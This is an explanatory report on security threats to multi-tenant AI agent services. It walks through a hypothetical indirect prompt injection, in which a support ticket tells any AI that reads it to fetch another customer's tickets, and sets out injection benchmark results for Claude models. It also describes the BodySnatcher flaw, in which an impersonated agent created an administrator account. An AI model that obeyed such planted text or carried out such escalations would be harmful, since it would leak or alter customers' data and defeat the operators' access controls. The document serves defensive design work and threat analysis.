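# Threat models for multi-tenant AI agent services: impersonation, permission creep and data isolation failure

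## How customers share one system, and what an agent adds

A multi-tenant service is a system that serves many customer organisations, called tenants, from one shared installation. Much of the business software that companies rent over the internet works this way, including software for payroll, sales records and customer support. Each tenant sees only its own data, as if it were the only customer, and the operator has to maintain that separation on every request. Operators now add AI agents to these services. An agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the next step and carries it out by calling other programs. Users can ask for a result in ordinary words and leave the lookups and edits to the agent.

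A threat model specifies what a system must protect, from whom, and under what assumptions. For agents in multi-tenant services, it must cover three failures. In impersonation, a session acts for the wrong person or customer. In permission creep, an agent's usable authority grows beyond what its current task needs. In a data isolation failure, a permission check doesn't account for which customer the data belongs to. Each can lead to cross-tenant access, which means reading or changing one tenant's data from a session that belongs to, or is working for, another tenant. All three failures predate language models and arise from how customers share a system.

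### Separate databases, separate schemas, shared tables

The choices for how customers share one system have changed little since Chong, Carraro and Wolter described them at Microsoft in *Multi-Tenant Data Architecture* (2006). The paper uses "tenant" to mean an organisation and "end users" to mean the people who work there. The tenant decides which end users get accounts and how much of its data each may see.

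The simplest design gives each tenant a separate database. The database's access controls keep other tenants out, and restoring one tenant after a failure means restoring one backup. This design costs more because a server can hold only so many databases, and Chong and colleagues regarded it as the premium option, for banks or keepers of medical records that might refuse anything less. A second design puts the tenants in one database but gives each its own schema, a named group of tables. This fits more tenants on a server, but restoring one of them is awkward because a backup of the database holds everybody's data. The cheapest design mixes all tenants' records in the same tables, with a tenant ID column to show which tenant each row belongs to.

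AWS's *Decision matrix*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business for PostgreSQL database users, rates these designs and a fourth, in which each tenant gets its own database server.

| Design | Data isolation | Infrastructure cost | Adding a tenant | Tenants that a change affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate server for each tenant | Best | Highest | Very slow | One |
| Separate databases | Better | Moderate | Moderately slow | One |
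| Separate schemas | Better | Moderate | Moderately slow | One |
| Shared tables | Worse | Lowest | Fastest | All |

Shared tables are cheap because adding a customer takes little more than a new value in a column. According to Microsoft's *Multitenant SaaS database tenancy patterns*, one such database could hold millions of tenants if each needs little storage. Sharing a table also creates the risk. With separate databases, a query that doesn't specify the customer still reads only one customer's data, because the connection reaches only that customer's database. In a shared table, the same mistake returns everyone's rows. Microsoft concedes that the design "necessarily sacrifices tenant isolation" and tells developers to make sure that no query exposes more than one tenant's data. Chong and colleagues had argued that shared storage can also offer strong security, though it takes more sophisticated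 design, and called it a common misconception that only physical separation is secure enough. The two statements are compatible because sharing removes a barrier that works whatever the programmers do, and the programmers then have to build and maintain another.

Agents give operators even more reason to share one system among customers. Arceo and Narsing (2026), who work at the business software company Red Hat, write in *Securing the Agent* that the naive way to keep customers apart in an agent service is to copy the document stores, model endpoints and tool settings for each one. Costs then rise with the number of customers rather than with actual use. If N customers each need M model endpoints, the operator runs N × M endpoints, while a shared system needs only M. Arceo and Narsing therefore share the model and try to control what reaches it.

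### One web request, from login to database row

For example, a helpdesk service might store support tickets for two customers, Alder and Birch, in one table with a tenant column. Dana, a consultant for both companies, has accounts at both.

In the morning, Dana logs in, and an identity provider, the system that keeps the accounts, checks her password. Establishing who is asking is called authentication. The provider then issues a signed access token, a short record of who Dana is and what she may reach, with a cryptographic signature that exposes any later alteration. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes a working service whose tenants are hotels. Its tokens list groups, and each group names a tenant. Dana's token would list two groups, one for Alder and one for Birch. A user's entitlement is the full set of tenants and resources that the user may reach.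 In the paper's notation, E(*p*) is the set of tenants that a user *p* may reach, so E(Dana) = {Alder, Birch}.

Dana has Alder's work to do today, so she picks Alder from a menu. Alder is now her working tenant, the one her current task concerns, which is narrower than her entitlement. The web page keeps her choice and attaches it to each request as the tenant context. When she clicks "open tickets", her browser sends the token, the tenant "alder" and the status "open".

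The server verifies the signature. Next comes authorization, the decision whether this user may do this thing: is Alder in E(Dana)? It is, so the server's code builds a database query:

`SELECT id, subject FROM tickets WHERE tenant_id = 'alder' AND status = 'open'`

The condition on `tenant_id` is the tenant filter. It is the only thing that keeps Birch's tickets off Dana's screen, and a programmer had to remember to write it.

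An operator can also hand this job to the database through row-level security, which the *Row Security Policies* chapter of the PostgreSQL manual explains. The owner of a table attaches a policy to it, an expression that is true or false for each row. The database evaluates this expression before the conditions in the user's query, except that a few functions that cannot leak information may run first, and drops every row for which the expression is not true. If the owner switches row security on but writes no policy, nobody subject to it sees any rows. With a policy that limits each connection to one tenant's rows, a query that lacks a tenant condition returns only Alder's tickets, as long as the application has correctly told the database that the connection is for Alder.

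Superusers and accounts with a special attribute bypass row-level security. The table's owner also bypasses it by default, so an application that connects as the owner gets no filtering unless someone has forced the policy on owners too. AWS's *PostgreSQL pool model* recommends row-level security for shared tables but cautions that some customers might not find this logical separation sufficient and might ask for more.

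Baig and colleagues call the check in the middle of this chain parameter-mediated authorization. The caller names a tenant *t*, and the service returns that tenant's rows if *t* is in E(*p*) and refuses otherwise. They describe it as by far the most common way to build a multi-tenant service. It assumes, though developers rarely say so, that the caller is a deterministic program. Dana's browser sends "alder" because she chose Alder and fixed code passed her choice along. To make it send "birch", an attacker has to change that code or steal her credential.

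### The same request through an agent

Now the operator adds an assistant, and Dana asks it for a summary of Alder's open tickets about refunds. The model can only produce text, so it cannot access the database directly. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request to a program with arguments that the model writes.

Most such calls could in principle use any format, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024, gives them a common one, so developers don't have to write a separate connector for every pairing of a model with a data source. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of the protocol's security, distinguish three roles. The host is the application that Dana uses, and it runs the conversation with the model. The client is a component inside the host that handles the protocol. The server is a separate program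 that offers tools and can also offer ready-made prompts and resources, which are data for the model to read. In the helpdesk, the request goes as follows.

1. The server advertises its tools, each with a name and a list of the arguments that it accepts.
2. The host gives the model Dana's request, the conversation so far and the list of tools.
3. The model writes a call, such as `list_tickets(tenant="alder", status="open", text="refund")`.
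4. The host may apply a policy or ask Dana to approve the call. The client then sends it to the server with her token.
5. The server verifies the token, checks that Alder is in her entitlement and runs the filtered query.
6. The tickets go back into the model's context, meaning the text that the model reads before it writes anything further. It then writes either another call or the summary.

Step 5 is the old web request almost unchanged. The difference lies in where the values come from.

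| Value | Source in the web request | Source in the agent request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and entitlement | Identity provider, in the signed token | The same |
| Working tenant | Dana's menu choice, which fixed code carries | **The model**, if the tool has a tenant argument |
| Which operation to run | Dana's click | **The model** |
| Status, search words, ticket numbers | Dana's entries and clicks | **The model** |
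| Number and order of requests | Dana | **The model** |
| Reference to earlier work | Session record on the server | **The model**, if the server uses handles |
| Tenant filter | Server code or database policy | The same, unless the tool accepts whole queries |

The row on earlier work reflects a recent change. In 2025, Gaire and colleagues described MCP as a protocol of continuous sessions between client and server. The July 2026 specification dropped the protocol-level session, so each request is now independent. A server that has to remember something between calls can issue a handle, a short reference to the stored state. Model Context Protocol (2026), the standard's own blog, recommends that the model pass the handle back as an argument. This makes servers easier to run in large numbers, but it also gives the model one more value to pass and creates a new risk. If a server accepts a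 handle without checking whose state it refers to, it could give one customer access to another's state.

The argument values "are model output", as Baig and colleagues put it. They depend on everything in the context, and in a helpdesk much of the context comes from strangers. Dana does not choose the values directly, and nobody can work them out from her identity.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

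Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when the model retrieves it in content such as a web page, an email or a support ticket.

Suppose a shopper at Alder files a complaint about a refund and adds a line telling any AI system that reads it to collect Birch's tickets as well. When Dana asks for her summary, the complaint enters the model's context as text alongside her request. If the model follows the added line, its next tool call names "birch" as the tenant. The server verifies Dana's token, finds Birch in her entitlement and returns the rows. No check has failed, but Birch's data is now in a session working for Alder, which is cross-tenant access. The shopper would see that data only if the agent also sent it somewhere they could read it, such as a reply to the ticket. If Dana's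 token had listed only Alder, the server would have refused the call.

The best-known real case of indirect injection involved only one customer's data. In *EchoLeak*, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, the planted text arrived by email. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on the risks of agents, describes a variant in which the victim later asks for a summary of the email thread, and the assistant gathers earlier messages and attachments and sends them out. Copilot leaked the data outside the organisation using the victim's own permissions, but the session had read nothing that belonged to another tenant.

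Computer scientists called this kind of problem a "confused deputy" long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use, so the operators had given it permission to write any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

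The customer had no right to access the billing file, which the compiler had no reason to use. Hardy blamed the fault on the compiler running with authority from two sources, the customer who invoked it and the operators who installed it, without being able to indicate which it was using for a given file. In general, a confused deputy is a program induced to use its own authority by someone who lacks that authority.

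Hardy considered several fixes and found problems with most of them. The compiler could refuse file names in its home directory, but some customers might have legitimate files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but that was not the only sensitive file. The engineers added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Meanwhile, the rule for opening a file grew to fourteen logical operators. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are objects that both identify a resource and authorise their holder to use it. A customer could then give the compiler a capability for an output file, but not one for the billing file, because the customer would not have one.

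The helpdesk has the same structure. The agent acts with Dana's authority over Birch, the shopper has none, and the name "birch" alone is enough to make the agent use that authority. A design based on Hardy's approach would give the agent a reference to Alder's tickets for the morning and no way to name Birch's. Baig and colleagues call this kind of agent a "stochastic deputy", meaning that its choices come from a model that cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

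### What needs protecting, and from whom

The service must protect each tenant's records and documents from unauthorized reading and alteration. Baig and colleagues set a goal they call scope confinement: for every user *p*, and for every sequence of tool calls in that user's session, the rows returned must belong to tenants in E(*p*). Dana's session met this goal even though the shopper's injected line drew Birch's tickets into work for Alder, because Birch is in E(Dana). A stricter goal would confine the session to the working tenant. Baig and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that scope confinement is the strongest goal available without also limiting which of a user's tenants the agent may act for. The two goals coincide for a clerk who works only at Alder, but they differ for consultants, resellers and support staff, who have the widest access.

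Three kinds of attacker matter. A malicious tenant is a paying customer, say someone at Birch, who words requests to draw out Alder's data; Arceo and Narsing put this case first. An outsider has no account but can plant text where an agent will read it, as the shopper did. A low-privilege user has a genuine login with few permissions and tries to exceed them. Baig and colleagues assume this user can bypass the agent and send requests straight to the tool server, with forged or replayed headers. Arceo and Narsing consider a similar case, in which a compromised client program skips its own checks or calls an endpoint that has none.

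Some failures need no attacker. One example from Arceo and Narsing is a buggy tool that leaks one tenant's data through its output or side effects. A helpdesk tool that cached recent results by ticket number alone would give Birch's ticket 1042 to someone at Alder who asked for their own ticket 1042. The model can also get the tenant wrong, because its choice of arguments isn't guaranteed to be correct and may vary even when the input is the same.

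Every threat model excludes some attacks. Baig and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot forge the identity provider's signature, obtain the database password, run code on the server or change its source code. Arceo and Narsing likewise trust the server process, and they exclude dishonest staff with access to the infrastructure, attacks that infer data from timing or caches, and attempts to extract the model. They also assume that the provider maps each token to the right tenant, that nobody can change a document's ownership label once it is in the system, and that the search database applies the filters it receives.

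Neither team trusts the model. Arceo and Narsing assume that it may leak anything that enters its context, and Baig and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls which tools it calls and with what arguments. Most models usually behave better than this, but a defence that works under these assumptions does not depend on which model the operator uses.

The mapping from token to tenant deserves the most suspicion of the remaining assumptions, because every later check relies on it. Baig and colleagues found such a defect in their own code during development. Their parser accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, and converted them to ordinary ones, so group names that looked different to an administrator could map to the same tenant.

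### Where OWASP's list puts these risks

OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used rankings of software security risks, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its entries are coded ASI01 to ASI10, and the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), links most of them to incidents. The edition has 2026 in its title, and OWASP (2025) still presented it as the current one at the start of December 2026.

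The list sorts risks by how an agent goes wrong, and no entry's title mentions the tenant boundary. Impersonation and permission creep both fall mainly under ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, which Sotiropoulos, who chaired the work on the list, explains as an agent inheriting more authority than it should have. The example is a confused deputy. A coding assistant accidentally passes its powerful access token to a less privileged agent during a handover, and an attacker gets that agent to delete a private repository or make it public. Forged messages between agents, another route to impersonation, come under ASI07. The shopper's planted line would count as ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, and the resulting call for Birch's tickets as ASI02, Tool Misuse.

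Data isolation failures are harder to place on the OWASP list. *OWASP ASI06*, a glossary from the security vendor PointGuard AI, puts "cross-tenant vector bleed", a leak between customers through a shared search index, under Memory and Context Poisoning. But a tool whose author forgot the tenant filter doesn't clearly fit any of the ten entries, perhaps because the same ordinary mistake can occur in software without an agent. A team that checked the entries one by one could miss it.

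In September, OWASP (2026) published the 2026 edition of its companion list, which covers language model applications in general. OWASP checked the experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents before publication and mapped the list to the agentic one. Excessive Agency, the entry for systems with more tools or permissions than they need, rose from sixth in 2025 to third. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that expert judgment and the incident record agreed most clearly on this entry, and that the task is to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts."

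## The main views on what should keep customers apart

Engineers broadly agree that something must limit the harm a tricked agent can do. They disagree about whether that should be the application's own checks, the design of the tools, the credential, the model, or separate infrastructure for each customer. Supporters of each approach also differ on what agents change, but an operator can use several approaches at once.

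### Ordinary access-control discipline

The most conservative view is that agents expose mistakes backend programmers have been making and fixing for decades. Ra'fat, in *Multi-Tenancy Is the Real Agent Platform Problem*, calls the remedy "normal backend security applied to an agent runtime". The server determines the tenant, user and role once, from the login and a membership lookup, and puts them in a fixed record that travels with the request. A step without this record fails with an error before the model runs. The storage code also reads the tenant from the record, so callers don't pass it as an argument and can't forget it or get it wrong.

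In the helpdesk, Dana's agent would receive a ticket store that covers only Alder. The shopper's planted line could still make the model search for odd things, but no search would reach Birch's rows. Ra'fat says the model should never decide who owns data, and considers a prompt instruction to respect the boundary the weakest layer available. The leaks Ra'fat warns about most come from less obvious places than the main database query, such as a cache key with no tenant in it, or a queued job that carries an object's ID but not the customer it is for. Ra'fat proposes testing each of these places by having one tenant write a fact and a second tenant request the same subject ID. The second tenant must get nothing back.

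Developers who use standard login systems still have to keep customers apart themselves. MCP's authorization rules cover how a server validates a token and confirms that the token was meant for it. Crosley points out on a personal blog that the server still has to map that token to a user, role, tenant, tool and resource. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about programming interfaces, similarly complains that the standards for a well-built MCP server have existed for years, yet many of the servers now shipping give the agent a long-lived key and access to everything the key unlocks.

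*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) offers broader support. It compares the parts of one family of agents with their counterparts in an ordinary computer system and names the protection each agent part lacks. For example, an agent's add-on skills run with the agent's full privileges, whereas phones confine each installed app to a sandbox with limited permissions. These agents also load third-party plugins without the signatures that operating systems require on kernel modules, even from trusted authors. If missing protections like these are the whole problem, engineers already know how to supply them.

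### The model must not choose the tenant

Baig and colleagues argue that a team can validate every request correctly and still leak data. The server that returned Birch's tickets did check Dana's entitlement. They attribute the fault to who chose the tenant. They define a stochastic deputy by three conditions, all of which must hold.

1. **Delegated authority.** The deputy holds authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it selects which of them to use.
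2. **Non-deterministic selection.** Nothing guarantees that the selection is correct. The same input can lead to different uses of authority, and no proof ties the choice to what the requester may reach.
3. **Channel confusion.** Instructions and data reach the deputy through one channel, so anyone who can place text there competes with the user's own instructions.

Hardy's compiler met the first condition but not the other two. It did the same thing each time with the same file name, and it never treated a customer's source code as instructions from the operators. Its programmers could therefore hope to repair it by adding a check on whose authority it was using. Channel confusion rules out that repair for a language model, because the check would itself depend on telling instructions from data. The second condition rules out the usual fallback of testing the program until everyone trusts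 it. Passing trials limits how often the deputy is likely to fail, but doesn't show that it can't. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Baig and colleagues are less clear about the capability, Hardy's preferred remedy. Early in the paper they list it among the fixes that channel confusion defeats, but later they say it maps precisely onto their design. The two statements are consistent if the capability replaces the agent's wider authority instead of being added to it. An agent can still use the wrong reference if it holds references to both Alder's and Birch's tickets, but not if it holds only Alder's.

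Parameter-mediated authorization is safe when, for a given user *p*, the text of the caller's program determines which tenant *t* a request names, and an attacker who controls neither that text nor the user's credential cannot influence it. This is true of Dana's browser but not of her agent.

While the premise holds, a user reads only data that she may reach and also asked for. Once it fails, the second half of that guarantee disappears and only the entitlement is left:

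Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), taken over every *t* in E(*p*)

Rows(*t*) is the set of rows that belong to tenant *t*, and ⋃ joins those sets into one. A single successful injection can therefore reach the rows of every tenant in the user's entitlement, whichever tenant she was working for. For Dana, that is Rows(Alder) ∪ Rows(Birch), and for a manager who oversees 40 customers' helpdesks, it is the rows of all 40. If each tenant has 1,000 tickets and the current task concerns one tenant, the formula gives these figures.

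| User | Tenants in the entitlement | Tickets within reach of one injection | Of these, tickets outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk at Alder | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Dana | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Manager | 40 | 40,000 | 39,000 |

The server's check would let the manager's agent read all 40 tenants but stop it from reading a forty-first. The formula gives an upper limit because the agent may need many calls to collect everything, and the attacker still needs a way to get the data out. In the hotel service that Baig and colleagues studied, most users had small entitlements, and the few who ran whole portfolios of hotels accounted for most of this risk.

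Baig and colleagues say filtering hostile text is worth doing, but it can't guarantee that an agent will request only its own tenant's data. An instruction to request only Alder's data is itself text in the context, with no more authority than the attacker's text. Any filter also misses some attacks, and even a small miss rate can be expected to produce leaks over a large number of requests. They would instead remove the tenant from the tool's arguments, derive it from the signed credential and apply the tenant filter below the agent, so that the model has no way to request another tenant's data.

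This design alone doesn't reduce Dana's figures in the table, because scope confinement permits exactly the union in the formula. When a tool must work on one of several tenants, the design also lets an earlier tool call select the tenant, if the server checks the selection against the entitlement. An agent making that selection could still pick Birch. To limit Dana's reach to Alder, the operator must also tie the session to her working tenant.

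*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) takes the same position on agents in general. It argues that the system around a model should not trust the model, just as an operating system doesn't trust the programs it runs, and should enforce its security rules whatever the model proposes.

### Two identities, and credentials that are narrow and brief

A third view locates the problem in the credential the agent uses. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) observes that agents often impersonate their users, for instance by operating a web browser as the user, and that outside services can't tell the two apart. It proposes delegation instead, in which the access token names both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it. A helpdesk could then let Dana open both companies' tickets herself but limit her agent to Alder's, and its logs would show whether Dana or her agent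 made each request.

In *Asana's MCP Bug Wasn't Unique*, Levy, who writes for the identity company SPIRL, discusses a bug that could have exposed one customer's data to users at another. Levy reads it as a confused deputy problem and wants a check between the model and its tools that uses both identities. Pomerium's *MCP Security* locates the vulnerability in the agent's "unchecked authority" rather than in the prompt. It argues that injection does damage because the agent already holds broad privileges and nothing evaluates them again when it acts. Both companies sell products for this kind of control, but the argument doesn't depend on their products.

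Several designs narrow what a credential permits and shorten its life. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one in which a vault keeps the real credentials and gives the agent only an opaque reference. When the agent needs a service, the vault either makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. In another design, the agent asks the identity provider for authority, and the provider sends a consent request to the user's phone before issuing anything. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) also covers tokens for which a system selects permissions by how well their meaning matches the task. If a language model judges that match, that judgment reintroduces some of the uncertainty.

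Handovers between agents need additional safeguards. *AIP* (2026), short for Agent Identity Protocol, examines MCP and A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. It finds that when one agent delegates a task to another, neither protocol verifies the first agent's authority, limits the second's or records the handover. It lists seven properties that agent identity needs, and no existing solution it surveys has more than four. It proposes a chain of signed tokens in which each holder can pass on less authority than it received.

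Narrow credentials limit access to the tenants named in the credential, instead of all the tenants the user is entitled to access. A token for one tenant would cut the manager's reach from 40,000 tickets to 1,000. Security then depends on how the token is requested. If fixed code requests it after the manager picks a customer from a menu, an attacker can't influence the request. If the agent requests tokens while it works, a line of text planted by an attacker can make it request another customer's token, and the issuer's check will pass because the manager is entitled to that customer's data. The consent request on the phone protects against this if the manager reads it.

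### Models and detectors can learn to refuse

Dana's server can check that "birch" is on her list, but it can't detect that the idea came from a shopper's complaint. The model does receive the complaint, so training it to recognise such text could stop the request at its source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models to rank instructions by source, with the system first, then the developer, then the user, and tool output last. The shopper's line arrives as tool output, so the model should treat it as information and ignore the command.

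In training, the model gets conflicting instructions from a trusted role and a less trusted one, and a short program checks whether its answer obeyed the trusted role. The tasks are kept simple so that a failure shows the model followed the wrong instruction, rather than that the task was too hard. A version of GPT-5 Mini trained this way scored 0.95 on conflicts between system and user instructions, up from 0.84. It also resisted injections in tool output better, including kinds that were not in its training. Its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40, possibly as a side effect of the training.

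Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the strongest figures for this view in its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5. They come from a benchmark that builds on a public competition described by Dziemian and colleagues in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). In the competition, 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Against Opus 5, an attacker succeeded on the first try 0.2% of the time and within 15 tries 2.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic on his blog as calling the new model "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

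Anthropic adds probes that check tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction, and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls before they run, so an attack has to get past both. In a test of 129 browser scenarios, attackers had ten attempts at each. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, they succeeded in 11 scenarios without safeguards and in none with both layers on.

The developers acknowledge that training and detection are not a complete defence. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that a 1% success rate for attacks on its browser agent "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune. The argument for training and detection is that they improve with each release and also help where access control can't, such as when an attacker steers an agent into misusing data it is allowed to read.

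### Separate infrastructure for customers who need assurance

Customers, such as the banks that Chong and colleagues had in mind, demand separate infrastructure more than researchers do. A shared system depends on many mechanisms that must each work on every request, and a failure in one can affect every customer.

Baig and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this worry, although they run a shared system themselves. Services often keep database connections open and reuse them across requests. If a connection still carries the previous user's tenant setting, the next user reads the wrong customer's rows, even though every query is correct and the audit log doesn't reveal the error. Baig and colleagues avoid this by opening a new connection for each request. In their production version, however, the database account can read every row of every table, so code that bypasses the filter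 can read every customer's data. With a separate database and account for each customer, the same mistake would expose only one customer's data.

Some engineers who don't argue for full separation recommend it in particular places. Ra'fat advises separate search indexes where a shared one can't enforce the tenant filter reliably. Willison, agreeing with the security researcher Johann Rehberger, wrote in August 2026 that a sandbox is the only safe way to run agents that might attract an attacker. He was writing about coding agents on one user's machine, but his reasoning also applies to multi-tenant services, because a barrier around the agent holds however badly the agent behaves.

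This kind of barrier does little to protect Dana's clients. Even if Alder and Birch kept their tickets on different continents, an agent with her logins to both could carry data from one to the other. Pomerium argues more generally that isolating servers is sound practice but addresses the wrong risk, because the danger is an authorised program doing something nobody intended. Separation protects Dana's clients only if each client also has its own agent.

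### Where the views part

A helpdesk could use all of these safeguards: a ticket store that covers only Alder, tools without a tenant argument, a ten-minute token that names both Dana and her agent, a well-trained model, and a separate database for each customer that is a bank. But the people who hold these views still disagree on four points, and which safeguard an operator can leave out depends on those points.

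One disagreement is over whether an agent is just another client. If it is, the server was right to return Birch's tickets, because Dana has an account there and her client requested them. Baig and colleagues argue that the system behaved as its designers specified, and that "the specification is the vulnerability". API Evangelist takes a middle position, that the standards are old but the client is now a probabilistic system that people can manipulate with words. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) also falls between the two, finding that traditional principles stop many attacks on agents but that some classes of attack are new. It adds that a provable defence needs a firm assumption, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers in cryptography, and that nobody has yet settled on an equivalent for agents.

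Ra'fat's approach already meets the main demand that Baig and colleagues make, because it takes the tenant from the login and a membership lookup, never from the model. It is also stricter than their formal goal, because the record holds one tenant rather than a list. They object to the looser practice of validating whatever tenant the caller names. A team that says ordinary security is enough should therefore check which of these two practices it follows.

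*Provable Authority* (2026) offers a way to limit an agent's authority over many steps within one organisation's records. Before each act, its system looks up the agent's current authority, reserves capacity against limits on single transactions and on the total, and only then issues a credential that works once. If a helpdesk agent could refund $100 at a time and $500 in all, the sixth $100 refund would fail even though it is within the single-refund limit. Different organisations' systems are not yet compatible. *AI Identity* reports that the US standards institute NIST and industry groups see the lack of a standard format for chains of delegation as an obstacle to adoption.

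Limiting the spread of information is harder than limiting spending. Suppose Dana's agent uses an access token for one customer, Alder, to read a complaint in the morning, then uses a token for another customer, Birch, to draft a reply in the afternoon, all in the same conversation. Both tokens are valid and both calls are permitted, but what the agent learned about Alder is still in the model's context when it writes to Birch. Checks on individual calls miss this, even if the tokens are short-lived. Starting a new conversation for each customer would prevent it, if the agent keeps no memory between conversations.

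**Whether model behaviour counts as a control.** Schneier (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The July figures support both claims. At a success rate of 0.2%, about 20 of every 10,000 hostile messages that a service's agents read would work. That may overstate the danger from ordinary attackers, since the benchmark uses attacks selected because they transfer well. Persistent attackers do better. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with extended thinking. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the scenarios were broken at least once. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but the true failure rate could still be about 2% per scenario.

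Willison wrote in June, after about 6,000 attacks on one agent had failed, that he still wouldn't deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. A leak between customers is irreversible once a competitor has read the data. Even when a request isn't hostile, the model may be unable to tell whether it is allowed. If the manager asks for a comparison of two customers, the answer depends on their contracts, which the model may never have seen. In a 373-trial experiment by Baig and colleagues, some models declined requests like this and others complied. Training and detection are worth using because they make leaks rarer, but they don't justify letting the model choose the tenant.

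**Whether shared infrastructure is acceptable.** Arceo and Narsing accept shared infrastructure because their server checks what each tenant may see before anything reaches the shared model. A customer who can't accept their assumptions, such as a trustworthy server process, has a reason to pay for separation. They also concede that only a separate model for each tenant would fully isolate what a model has absorbed in training, and call this impractical at scale. Besides costing more, complete separation would limit what agents can do. The manager with 40 customers would need 40 agents, none of which could compare one customer's tickets with another's, and that comparison may be why the manager wanted an agent.

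## Impersonation: sessions that act for the wrong person or customer

An agent service uses its session context to determine who is asking, for which tenant, and with what history. In the helpdesk, the context holds Dana's identity, her choice of Alder for the morning and the conversation so far. Impersonation occurs when part of that context is false and the service acts on it.

A session can act for the wrong person or customer in two ways. The service may attach it to the wrong account, so that a stranger's requests run as Dana's. Or Dana may have logged in properly, but text that somebody else wrote changes what her agent does or which customer it works for. The two look alike at the ticket database, because both produce requests that carry Dana's authority but that she never made. Many engineers would call only the first case impersonation and would call the second prompt injection.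 The two cases also need different remedies, because a stronger login keeps strangers out of Dana's account but doesn't stop a hostile complaint from changing what her own agent does.

### BodySnatcher: an email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run IT support and staff requests. Each customer works in its own copy, called an instance. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported that a stranger who knew an employee's email address could act as that employee without a password or a second login step. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher, and it is publicly registered as CVE-2025-12420.

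An attacker could get in through Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot. Employees often talk to it from Slack or Microsoft Teams, so ServiceNow has to verify that each message came through a genuine integration and identify the employee who wrote it. A record called a provider holds the rules for both checks. The flaw combined three design choices.

1. **One secret for every customer.** When ServiceNow added AI agents, it shipped new providers through which outside agents could reach its own. These providers authenticated the caller by a fixed secret, and the secret was identical on every customer's instance.
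2. **Account linking by email.** After a caller presented the secret, the provider linked the conversation to whichever account had the email address given in the message. It asked for no further proof, and Virtual Agent then treated everything in the conversation as that user's.
3. **Agents that ran as the linked user.** An internal workflow could start any active agent with the linked user's permissions, even an agent that the customer had never made available in a chat channel.

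AppOmni judged that the first two choices did little harm by themselves. An impostor could write to the support staff in an administrator's name, which is useful for phishing, but the replies went to a preset address and the impostor never saw them. Agents removed that obstacle because they can finish a job without the impostor seeing any replies. In a demonstration, Costello impersonated an administrator and used an example agent that ServiceNow had shipped to every customer, with a tool that could create records in any table. The agent created a new user and made it an administrator. Costello then set a password for the new account through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

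As a safeguard, the tool paused before each change and asked the user to approve it. But ServiceNow treated the impostor as the user, and the impostor could approve a change without seeing the request. The attack used no prompt injection. The agent did what its apparent user asked, so even a model that was fully resistant to injection would have behaved the same way.

ServiceNow scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The US National Vulnerability Database, which used an older version of the same scale, gave it 9.8, according to GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), a copy of the register entry. AppOmni lists these versions:

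| Component | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

The register entry differs slightly, listing affected agent versions from 5.0.26. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, according to The Hacker News, ServiceNow updated most of the instances it hosts and gave patches to customers who run the software themselves. The register entry followed on 12 January 2026.

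The Hacker News knew of no exploitation, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none" on 14 January. This is only limited reassurance because, as Costello told the trade publication TechInformed in *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn’t*, ServiceNow's conversation logs do not show whether the user who started a conversation was an impostor. An investigator would have to look for indirect signs, such as an administrator working from an unfamiliar network address or a new account with an outside email address.

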